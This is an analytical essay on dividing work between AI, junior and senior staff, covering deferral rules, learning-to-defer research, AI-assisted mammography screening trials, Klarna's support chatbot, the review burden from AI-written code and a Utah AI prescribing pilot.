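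Another explanation is that experts have little left to gain because the tasks are easy for them. This probably explains the results for AI scribes, which write up doctors' notes. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that scribes save time mainly for physicians who were slow at documentation, while efficient ones benefit very little. But having little to gain can only reduce an expert's benefit to zero, so it can't explain why METR's experienced developers were 19% slower with AI. They were also working on real problems in large projects, where there was plenty of time to save. A more plausible reason is that they knew things about their own code that the AI didn't, so directing it and correcting its output took longer than doing the work themselves.

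The third explanation is that people gain more from agents when they are skilled at directing them and checking their work. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) found that experienced developers plan before they let an agent start and check everything it produces. They considered agents suitable for straightforward, well-described tasks but not for complex ones. The consultants who did worse with GPT-4 show what can happen when people don't check its output carefully enough.

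I find this explanation plausible, but the skill it describes isn't the same as seniority. In Anand and Idan's trial, neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted the gains. Anthropic found that people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks, so an accountant who understands the problem may direct an agent well without being a strong programmer. A junior who checks carefully could therefore gain more than a senior who doesn't. How people use AI may also affect whether they acquire the skill. ITPro reports that in an Anthropic experiment where people learned to code with AI, participants who asked for explanations or worked out how the generated code functioned took longer but understood more. They chose this approach themselves, so some of the difference may reflect who they were rather than how they used AI.

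It is unclear whether newer tools have shifted the gains towards experts. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, found no study that varied the generation of AI while keeping developer experience and task difficulty the same. The early trials mostly gave assistants to ordinary workers for short tasks, while METR studied experts on long ones. To separate the effect of the tools from the effects of experience and task type, a trial would need to give juniors and seniors the same tasks, randomly assign no AI, an assistant or an agent, and measure how much correct, finished work each group produced. It should also test the participants later without AI.

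### More output per person does not reveal how many people a firm will hire

None of these trials measures hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues state that they had no data on wages, overall demand for labour or the skills of new recruits. As with the assistant in the 100-task example, the effect on jobs depends on how much the amount of work grows. The company could also respond to the large gains among novices by hiring more of them in place of experienced staff, or by looking for an AI that can work without novices.

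Even a benefit to workers can reduce the number of job openings. In the same study, fewer new workers quit after they got the assistant. By industry estimates, about 60% of contact-centre staff leave each year, so a centre with 100 workers has to hire 60. If better working conditions lowered turnover to 50%, ten fewer people would get a first job there each year, even though the centre employed the same number of people. Customers also asked to speak to a manager less often, which in a knowledge hierarchy means fewer escalations and less work for experts. The assistant could therefore change how many experts the company wanted even if it barely affected their own productivity.

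## Tests of which cases should go to AI, juniors or experts

An employer can use a deferral rule to decide, case by case, whether the AI, a junior or an expert gives the answer, instead of giving everyone the same AI assistant. In most tests, the best rule lets the AI decide the cases where its confidence is high and leaves the rest to people. Showing people the AI's prediction and letting them make every decision has usually worked less well.

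### The cheapest choice for each case

Let *c*ⱼ be the fee for having *j* handle a case, *e*ⱼ(*x*) the chance that *j* gets case *x* wrong, and *L* the loss from an error. The expected cost of giving case *x* to *j* is

$$c_j + L\,e_j(x),$$

and the rule picks whoever has the lowest total. Suppose an error costs 100, a junior charges 1 per case, a senior charges 6, and the AI is free.

| Case | Error rates (AI, junior, senior) | Cost with AI | Cost with junior | Cost with senior | Best choice |
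|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.5%, 1%, 0.5% | 0.5 | 2 | 6.5 | AI |
| Intermediate | 6%, 3%, 1% | 6 | 4 | 7 | Junior |
| Difficult | 20%, 12%, 3% | 20 | 13 | 9 | Senior |

The senior is at least as accurate as the AI and the junior on every one of these cases, but gets only one of them because of the fees. To be worth the fee, a junior has to be more accurate than the AI by over 1 percentage point, and a senior has to be more accurate than the junior by over 5.

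So the rule depends on how much the AI, junior and expert differ in accuracy on a particular case, and cases that are hard for AI may be easy for people. If the AI misreads a smudged form 30% of the time and people misread it 1% of the time, the junior should take it, at a cost of 2. A case that everyone often gets wrong can go to the AI. If the error rates are 40% for the AI, 39.5% for the junior and 38% for the expert, the costs are 40, 40.5 and 44, so neither person's extra accuracy is worth paying for. In a knowledge hierarchy, that case would go to the experts.

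In this example, juniors would lose work to better AI sooner than seniors would. The AI takes over the intermediate case once its error rate falls from 6% to below 4%, but it takes over the difficult case only once its error rate falls from 20% to below 9%. The rule also leaves out what juniors learn from doing cases. If the AI's error rate on the intermediate case were 3.5%, the case would go to the AI under the rule, but a firm that valued what a junior learns from it at more than 0.5 would still give it to the junior.

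The rule picks one person before anyone starts, whereas a hierarchy lets the junior try first. Suppose a junior attempts the difficult case, recognises three quarters of their own errors and escalates only those. If the senior does no worse than usual on the escalated cases, the average cost is about 4.8, compared with 9 for going straight to the senior. Letting the junior try first has the lower average cost as long as they recognise more than about 37% of their errors.

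Expert time may also run out. Suppose a senior can handle 10 cases today, but 20 cases like the difficult one arrive along with 10 harder ones. Each harder case would cost 31 with a junior, 11 with the senior and even more with the AI. Compared with a junior, the senior saves 4 on each difficult case and 20 on each harder one, so the senior should take the 10 harder cases and juniors should take the others. Adding a surcharge between 4 and 20 to the senior's fee gives the same result. Who should take a case therefore depends on what else came in that day. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) deals with this version of the problem, as did earlier work by Alves and colleagues on experts with limited workloads.

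### How a system learns the rule

Nobody knows the error rates for a new case, so a system has to estimate them. "Learning to defer" does this using past cases with records of both the right answer and the experts' answers. Raghu and colleagues (2019) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020) gave early statements of the problem.

A common design gives an AI classifier extra outputs for asking a person. If a system sorts X-rays into healthy and ill, and can call on one junior and one senior, it has four possible outputs: "healthy", "ill", "ask the junior" and "ask the senior". In training, the system gets a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer of its own. If it defers, the penalty is the person's fee, plus 1 if that person was wrong. With the numbers above, the penalty for asking the junior is 0.01 if the junior was right and 1.01 if not. The system with the lowest average penalty follows the cost rule.

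Training improves a system through many small adjustments, but a penalty that jumps from 0 to 1 doesn't show which ones would help. Researchers therefore train on a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss, and try to prove that minimising it leads to the same decisions as minimising the original penalty. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces surrogate losses from those for a single expert to the first for several experts, which Verma and colleagues introduced in 2023. It also develops new ones with stronger guarantees.

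Recent work makes the method more practical for workplaces where people differ in skill and cost. Collecting every expert's answer to every training case is expensive, and *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) reaches the same accuracy with less than 40% of those answers. In *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025), accuracy rose as the system gained a second and a third expert. This is unsurprising, because a good rule can ignore an expert who adds nothing. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) allows the available experts to change from one case to the next, as they would between shifts.

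Huang and colleagues point out that these systems typically treat human accuracy as fixed. This is a serious limitation because a radiologist who used to find cancer in fewer than 1 in 100 scans may read the remaining scans differently once AI has removed the easy ones.

### Whether the AI's confidence means anything

Many deferral rules rely on the AI's confidence, so that confidence has to be calibrated. Over a large group of answers, about 90% of those it gives with 90% confidence should be right. Suppose the AI reports 99% confidence on the intermediate case, where its true error rate is 6%. A firm using such a rule would put the AI's cost at 1 instead of 6 and choose it over the junior, who costs 4. The firm would lose 2 on each of these cases.

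Miscalibration is fairly easy to correct if the right answers to past cases are available. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether each of about 42,000 statements drawn from Wikipedia was true. They took the probabilities the model gave to "true" and "false" as its next word, sorted the resulting scores into 200 bins, and replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true. A firm would have to repeat this as its mix of cases changed.

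Calibrated confidence isn't enough to decide which cases should go to the AI and which to people. An AI that is right 73% of the time and reports 73% confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell cases apart. The decision also depends on how often people are wrong at each level of AI confidence, which can't be determined from the AI's score alone.

### Tests on recorded mammograms

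Breast screening suits a deferral rule because more than 99% of mammograms show no cancer, and radiologists spend most of their reading time on these. Ahsen, Ayvaci and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of AI and human task sharing for decision making*, compared three strategies: radiologists read everything, AI reads everything, or AI reads everything first and refers the ambiguous and high-risk cases to radiologists. They counted the costs of the technology, radiologists' time, follow-up examinations and lawsuits over missed cancers. Using data from an AI contest, they found that the third strategy, delegation, could cost 17.5% to 30.1% less than relying on radiologists alone.

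A simplified example shows when each strategy wins. Suppose a reading costs 30, an unnecessary recall 500 and a missed cancer 50,000, and that a radiologist catches 80% of cancers and recalls 10% of healthy women. For a woman whose risk the AI puts at *p*, the expected costs are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{AI clears her:}\quad & 50{,}000\,p\\
\text{AI recalls her:}\quad & 500\,(1-p)\\
\text{radiologist decides:}\quad & 30 + 10{,}000\,p + 50\,(1-p).
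\end{aligned}$$

The radiologist is the cheapest option when *p* is between about 0.2% and 4%. Full automation is therefore cheapest if the AI can place nearly everyone outside that range. Using only radiologists is cheapest if nearly everyone falls inside it, either because the AI can't separate high-risk from low-risk patients or because the disease is more common. This fits Ahsen's comment, in a University of Illinois news release, that delegation works best when prevalence is low or moderate and that high-prevalence populations may need more reading by experts.

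The law can also affect which scans go to AI. If courts made hospitals pay twice as much for a cancer missed by AI, the lower limit in the example would fall from 0.2% to about 0.09%, and radiologists would read more scans. *When Machines Will Take Over?* (Ahsen, Ayvaci and Mookerjee, 2023) found that cheaper AI could lead to either delegation or full automation, depending on how well the algorithm performs.

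The savings estimate is probably out of date, since the contest took place in 2016–17. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) reported that no single algorithm in the contest beat the radiologists. Today's AI could take more cases, and might make full automation the cheapest strategy in some places.

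Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, show more directly what a hospital gives up at each threshold. They used Mirai, an open-source AI, to score 114,229 past mammograms, 864 of them from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. They then calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the mammograms that scored at or below a given threshold.

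| | Cut-off 0.05 | Cut-off 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms nobody reads | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Cancers among them that radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| Unnecessary recalls avoided | 2,444 | 5,803 |

Only the third row measures the harm from the AI, because radiologists had missed the other cancers too. Moving from the lower cut-off to the higher one saves about 400 readings and 30 unnecessary recalls for every additional cancer missed.

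Radiologists might also find more of the cancers in the scans they still read. If they caught 30% of those they used to miss, the lower cut-off would not increase missed cancers overall, while the higher one would still lead to 121 more. But the 30% is hypothetical, and only screening trials can show whether radiologists improve at all.

Bernstein and colleagues call the 0.20 cut-off mathematically optimal because it maximises the sum of the share of cancers kept for reading and the share of healthy scans ruled out. Since healthy scans outnumber cancers by 131 to 1 in this sample, maximising that sum counts one missed cancer as equal to 131 unnecessary readings. Few hospitals would accept that trade-off if asked directly. A cost rule at least makes the trade-off explicit.

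Other studies of recorded or simulated screening also find that the choice depends on how much a health service will pay for better health. According to Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025), a hybrid strategy tested on over 41,000 Dutch mammograms cut reading work by 38% with similar detection and recall rates. In *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness of AI-assisted digital mammography*, the largest savings on screening came from leaving lower-risk scans to AI and giving the rest to one radiologist instead of two, but this cut the health benefit from 10.8 to 5.2 years of healthy life. *Cost Effectiveness Analysis of an AI-Assisted Breast Cancer Screening Programme in Singapore* found that AI alone would miss the fewest cancers but cause 4,097 false alarms, and that AI assisting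 a radiologist was better value for money.

### Radiologists who see the AI's prediction

In a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in decision tasks, while creative tasks tended to show gains. Combinations also did better where people alone were more accurate than the AI. However, only three of the experiments split the work between people and AI based on their strengths, as Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* notes. The meta-analysis is therefore evidence against routinely giving people AI advice on decisions, but it offers little evidence about deferral rules.

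In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied why advice fails to help. They had 227 professional radiologists assess 324 past chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. They used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

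The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's but were no more accurate on average. Seeing the predictions also slowed the radiologists down by about 4%. Access to clinical history improved their accuracy, so they could contribute by using information the AI never saw.

The average combines effects in opposite directions. AI predictions helped when they indicated with high confidence that a condition was absent, and did harm when they were uncertain. Uncertain predictions shouldn't harm someone who weighs evidence correctly, since they could give those predictions little weight.

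Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated its prediction as independent evidence, although both had looked at the same X-ray. In the best-fitting model,

$$\text{log odds after} = 0.88 \times \text{own log odds} + 0.26 \times \text{log of the AI's evidence},$$

where the AI's evidence is the factor by which its prediction would multiply the odds if it were independent. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the AI's evidence is a factor of 4. If the AI's evidence really were independent, the right answer would be 50%. If the AI had only noticed the same shadow as the radiologist, the right answer would still be 20%. The formula gives about 30% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian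 Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, likewise find that the overlap between what people and AI know helps determine whether advice improves or impairs decisions.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out the cheapest way to divide the X-rays between the AI, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with AI, at $10 per human reading. For airspace opacity, one of the conditions, AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100, because a radiologist would have to prevent roughly one missed diagnosis in ten readings to justify the $10 fee. When a missed diagnosis costs far more, radiologists should decide about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, they would use AI advice much more often.

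The AI in this study was an image classifier published in 2019, and Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to generative AI. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) uses recorded readings from 159 of the same radiologists to study the same three-way choice, again with a charge for each human reading.

### Dividing statements between people and AI

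The fact-checking study by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky tested complete deferral rules on new participants, which few studies do. The researchers first showed 1,501 members of the US public the calibrated GPT-4o estimates and measured participants' accuracy at each level of AI confidence. Participants could search the web and earned a bonus for each correct answer.

When the AI's estimate was 50%, people classified 62% of statements correctly, while the AI alone would have got 50% right. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, people did worse than if they had followed it. The best rule therefore has the AI classify those statements and gives people the rest. A second experiment tested this rule and several others.

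| Who decides | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% |
| People, who see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People, who see one of three levels of AI confidence | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without AI | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its estimate | 74.9% |

Accuracy under all the tested rules was within about 2 percentage points of what was predicted from the first experiment. When the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimate on the remaining cases made no measurable difference, because an unsure AI's estimate carries little information. If the law or public opinion requires a person to make every decision, the estimate is worth showing, and a simple three-level signal works as well as an exact probability.

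The researchers also estimated how the best rule would change with a much better AI. It would send 45.5% of statements to people with GPT-4o, but only 13.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol and web access. With the latter, AI alone would get 86.4% right, compared with 86.7% under the best rule. People would improve accuracy on the statements they received by about 3 percentage points, down from 5 with GPT-4o. At a loss of 100 per error, that would justify paying up to about 3 per statement, enough to cover the junior's fee in the first example but not the senior's.

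These are predictions based on how people performed in 2024, not results from a new trial. The participants were members of the public, and professional fact-checkers might remain useful on more statements. Still, the predictions illustrate how quickly a division of work can go out of date. If people saw the newer AI's estimate and made every decision themselves, they would get only 83.0% right, so having people review every case would lower accuracy.

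### Who should decide what to delegate

In the tests so far, a rule decides who handles each case, but in many workplaces the worker chooses whether to pass a task to AI. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) tested delegation in both directions in an experiment on classification tasks, using an AI that was more accurate than the participants. The results were better than the AI's alone when the AI delegated cases to people, but not when people delegated cases to the AI.

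The AI benefited even from working with people who performed poorly. This can happen when those people are more accurate than the AI on the cases that are unclear to it. For example, if three quarters of cases are clear to an AI and it is right on 95% of those and 35% of the rest, its overall accuracy is 80%. Giving the unclear cases to someone who is right only 60% of the time raises the total to about 86%.

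Now suppose this person chooses which 40% of the cases to pass to the AI. If they know exactly which 60% they can get right, and the AI is right on 80% of the others, overall accuracy is 92%. If they can't tell and choose at random, it is 68%, well below the AI's accuracy alone.

Fügener and colleagues found that people were closer to the second situation. Their participants misjudged which cases they could handle themselves, although they did not distrust the AI and tried diligently to follow a delegation strategy the researchers gave them. The fact-checking participants had the same problem. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, even though they saw the correct answer after every statement.

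People who misjudge their own ability need different help from people who misjudge the AI. In the fact-checking study, correcting people's overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would have added only 0.1. Radiologists, by contrast, mainly gave the AI too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may overrate themselves but accept advice. If so, juniors might need more help recognizing when a case is too hard for them, and experts more help using the AI's advice. This is a guess, because neither study compared juniors and experts in the same job.

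Seniority alone seems a poor guide to who should get AI advice. In the radiology experiment, 48% of radiologists improved with AI, and neither their experience nor their accuracy without AI reliably predicted which ones. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) found that radiologists who were better at judging their own accuracy gained more. An employer could measure this skill by asking people how sure they are of their judgments and comparing their confidence with how often they are right.

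It is less clear whether practice with AI solves the problem. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists at a hospital system that introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the cases the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. Patient mortality did not change. The radiologists may have learned when to trust the AI or become less willing to contradict it, and we can't tell which from agreement rates.

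## Working systems in which AI takes the easier cases

When AI takes the easier cases, experts save less time than the share of cases it takes would suggest, because the easy cases were also the quick ones. In breast screening, radiologists still have fewer mammograms to read, but in software, reviewers have more work than before because AI also writes much of the code they review.

### One reader or two in Swedish screening

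Screening programmes in Europe usually have two radiologists read every mammogram independently. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the women who need the second reader. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 before any radiologist saw it. Mammograms with a score of 10 went to two radiologists and all others went to one, and the radiologists could see the score. A radiologist therefore still read every mammogram, whereas in the strategy Ahsen and colleagues tested on past data, radiologists never saw the low-risk ones.

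ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that the AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings. Without AI, 100 women need 200 readings. A 44% cut leaves 112, so about 88 of every 100 women had a single reader.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, gives the final results for 105,915 women. It was published in *The Lancet* in January 2026 and mainly examines interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. The first two rows of the table are calculated from the published rates, assuming the two groups were of equal size.

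| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers, and it did so narrowly. The best estimate is a 12% fall, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

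Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers. Later screening would therefore probably have found many of the extra cancers, and a few might never have caused harm. Finding a cancer early can still help the patient, and the AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 versus 48). But the rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5% makes the benefit look bigger than the change in interval cancers does.

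### Routine use in Germany

German clinics have tried a more cautious arrangement. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every mammogram, and each could choose to use AI software that tags the mammograms it classes as clearly normal. If a radiologist using the software clears a mammogram that it classes as highly suspicious, it shows an alert prompting them to look again.

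When at least one of the two radiologists reading a mammogram used the AI, they found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 when neither did, and recalled slightly fewer women. Detection was 68% higher for ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become invasive, and 8% higher for invasive cancers, which is not statistically significant. The radiologists decided case by case when to use the AI, and they used it more often on mammograms it had tagged as normal. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this, but their study is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial. Some of them also work for Vara, which makes the software.

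The study's most informative cases are those where radiologists and the AI disagreed. Radiologists sent 8,032 mammograms for further discussion even though the AI had tagged them as normal. These led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancer diagnoses, or about 95 recalls per cancer. The AI's alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 diagnoses, or fewer than 3 recalls per cancer.

In the AI group of the study by Eisemann and colleagues, 59% of mammograms were tagged "normal". Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on these and 67 seconds on the others, so the tagged mammograms took up only 46% of reading time. If radiologists stopped reading them, the average reading time per mammogram would rise by a third. The study could not measure reading times without AI, and clearly normal mammograms are quick to read anyway, so the 39 seconds do not show that the tag made anyone faster.

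If nobody had read the tagged mammograms, detection would still have been an estimated 16.7% higher than without AI, and recalls an estimated 15% lower. This comparison counts only cancers that screening found, so it leaves out any that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

### How much of a radiologist's job is reading

Halving the number of readings saves little if radiologists spend most of their time on other work. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) estimates that reading Norway's 247,122 screening examinations in 2024 took about 6.5 full-time years. The country's breast centres have 70.7 full-time radiologist positions, so reading accounts for 9% of their work. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would cut that to 4.5%. This result was calculated rather than measured in a deployment, and it overstates the saving because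 it allows a minute per reading, when the measured average was 41 seconds.

Recalling a woman for further tests takes a radiologist about an hour, as long as 60 readings. Norway recalls 3.2% of screened women. If using AI raised this rate above about 4.9%, the extra recalls would take up all the time saved on reading. Hovda and colleagues show that at 5.5%, radiologists would have considerably more work than before.

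MASAI suggests that this need not happen. The AI cleared healthy women as reliably as two readers did, so the extra recalls should come mainly from the additional cancers. In a programme of Norway's size, these recalls would take radiologists about 0.3 full-time years, while 44% fewer readings would save about 2.9. The net saving would be less than 4% of their work, before counting the biopsies and other procedures that the extra cancers require.

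### When triage could do worse than joint reading

The Swedish arrangement keeps a human reader for low-risk mammograms. If the AI cleared these scans alone, a cancer would be found only if it looked suspicious to both the AI and a radiologist. In joint reading, where both examine every scan and either can flag it, the cancer has to look suspicious to only one of them. If each catches 80% of cancers and their mistakes are independent, AI-only clearance of low-risk scans finds 64% of cancers and joint reading finds 96%. The real gap is smaller because the AI and radiologists tend to miss the same faint signs.

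Dorri Kafrani, Daroudi and Mohammadzadeh (2026), in *Cost-effectiveness of AI-enhanced breast cancer screening in Iran*, simulated both AI triage and joint reading by AI and a radiologist. They assumed that triage finds 63% of stage I cancers, a radiologist alone 77%, and joint reading 89%. Annual joint reading was the best value, at $4,064 per year of healthy life gained, even though it raised false alarms from 3.4% to 7% of healthy women. False alarms have little effect on the model's results, partly because a biopsy in Iran costs about $22.

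The result follows largely from the assumed detection rates, so it is not evidence that triage has done worse in a clinic. A UK model by EEPRU, a health-economics research unit, had a similar result. In that model, AI alone was cheapest but led to more deaths, while one radiologist working with AI did at least as well as two radiologists and saved about £6 million a year. MASAI can't resolve the question because it compared its arrangement only with two unaided readers.

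### Customer support and Klarna

Customer-support chatbots close many cases without a human agent seeing them. In early 2024, Klarna introduced an AI assistant that answered customers first, though they could ask for a person instead. After a month, Klarna announced that the assistant was handling two thirds of customer chats, equivalent to the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers resolved their problems in under 2 minutes, down from 11, and repeat enquiries fell by 25%.

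Comparing 2 minutes with 11 is unfair to the human agents, since their average included the hard cases. If the chats that went to the AI would have taken a person 8 minutes each, and the remaining third took 17, the average before AI would be 11 minutes, as Klarna reported. The AI would then handle two thirds of the chats but save only 48% of the agents' time, and the average chat left for a person would be 55% longer than before. Klarna gave no such breakdown in its announcement, so the real figures could be better or worse.

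In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting human agents again so that customers could always reach a person, but it kept the AI assistant. It seems to have changed when customers are passed to a person rather than returned to the old system. If customers find it hard to get past the AI, the share of chats closed by AI can be high partly because some customers gave up.

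It isn't clear which chats got worse at Klarna. If the AI's own chats got worse, as they did in the Taobao trial of an AI agent, a firm that checked quality only on escalated cases would miss the decline.

### Who reviews code when AI writes it

AI coding tools increase the number of cases that reach people. To change a shared program, a programmer submits a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before accepting. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double their accepted pull requests within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 pull requests a month, up from 21, and AI had written about 90% of them.

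The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, partly because more people were submitting code, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level. The table shows the study's figures per 100 pull requests before the change.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
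| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |
| AI reviewed | 19 | 260 |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The number that each reviewer handled rose by about 60%. He and colleagues say that this load doubled, but they divide all pull requests, including those nobody reviewed, by the number of reviewers. Nearly all of the 60% increase was approvals without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month.

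Careful review also got slower. Among pull requests that received written comments, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first change to acceptance in 2026, up from 63 before the surge. The company kept up by letting more work bypass its reviewers, including through automatic approval in the last months of the study.

Quality did not fall on the available measures. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures can't detect code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The researchers also did not rate the difficulty of changes, so we can't tell whether the unreviewed ones were easy. There may have been a sensible deferral rule for choosing which changes could skip review, or reviewers may have run out of time, in which case the company was taking a risk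 that has not yet shown up in the data.

### Review load and seniority

The study by He and colleagues breaks down output by seniority, but it does not do so for reviewing. Adopting AI raised the number of pull requests by 27% among ordinary engineers and by 38% to 42% in the senior grades, a difference that was not statistically significant. The increase was largest among managers, at 86%, probably from a low base. Some of the people at the top of this hierarchy were therefore doing more first-line work.

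The best evidence on who does the reviewing comes from a much older tool, the preview of GitHub Copilot released in June 2021. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) examines its effect on Microsoft's open-source projects by comparing developers who used the programming languages it officially supported with developers who used others. The least active contributors made 43.5% more code changes and submitted 17.7% more pull requests. The core contributors reviewed 6.5% more and made 19% fewer changes of their own.

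A knowledge hierarchy would produce this pattern if AI helped first-line workers attempt more tasks without making their work much more reliable. Each pull request also needed slightly more rework. But "core" here refers to how active people were in a project, which is only a rough guide to expertise, and volunteers may respond differently from employees whose managers can hire more reviewers.

Giving the first review to AI may not reduce the work left for human reviewers. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) reports that after open-source projects adopted GitHub's AI reviewer, their maintainers reviewed 10% more pull requests, with 14% more comments on each. Submissions jumped in the first month, perhaps because people expected a quick response, and this may partly explain the increase in reviews. Submissions later fell below the level in projects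 without the tool. Somebody also has to check the AI's comments, which 89% of developers said they did in a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026).

Some developers skipped code review before they had AI agents, so AI does not explain all the code that now goes unreviewed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with AI. This gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a small number of very active people probably account for it. Among the contributors with the strongest signs of automation, the review rate was already only about 50% in early 2024 and later fell below 30%.

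### Code at Anthropic

Anthropic has gone further than the company He and colleagues studied. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a stock-market filing described in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026). In the three months through September, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. According to the filing, engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work instead of writing code line by line.

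Engineers can't be reviewing code the way they used to. One who spent 5% of the working day in 2024 reading colleagues' code would need more than two working days every day to read 45 times as much at the same pace. Either people read only a small part of the code or they read it far less closely. The filing says that Claude also reviews code, but not how much code goes into use without a person changing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had already become the constraint on Anthropic's output by June.

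The factor of 45 measures the amount of code, and the filing doesn't define a "contribution", so we can't use the figure to work out how much more useful software each engineer produces. It does show that the engineers' job has changed, but without figures by seniority, we can't tell whether the change favours experienced engineers.

### Prescribing in Utah

A pilot in Utah reduces human checking on a fixed schedule, whereas in software it declined as the volume grew. An AI from the company Nolla Health has been prescribing acne treatments to new patients since October 2026, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). It can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decision afterwards, and from then on checks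 only a weekly sample.

The schedule makes sense if the early checks can detect a dangerous error rate. Suppose the physician finds no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions. An AI that made such errors 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of passing this test, so the result would be fairly strong evidence that the true rate is lower. After 500 prescriptions without a serious error, that limit falls to about 0.6%. An error rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for acne cream but not for drugs that can kill. Rare errors would have to show up in the weekly samples, which could take a long time if the samples are small.

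The pilot's design makes it almost certain that physicians will do less work per prescription. But the quality of care depends on whether the AI recognises patients whose rash is not acne, and the pilot is too recent to have produced evidence on this.

### Whether experts ended up with less work

Radiologists in MASAI had fewer mammograms to read because the AI took over first-line work that these fully trained experts had been doing themselves, which was reading the easy cases. In the 100-task example, juniors did the easy tasks, so a weak AI that took those tasks left the number of experts unchanged.

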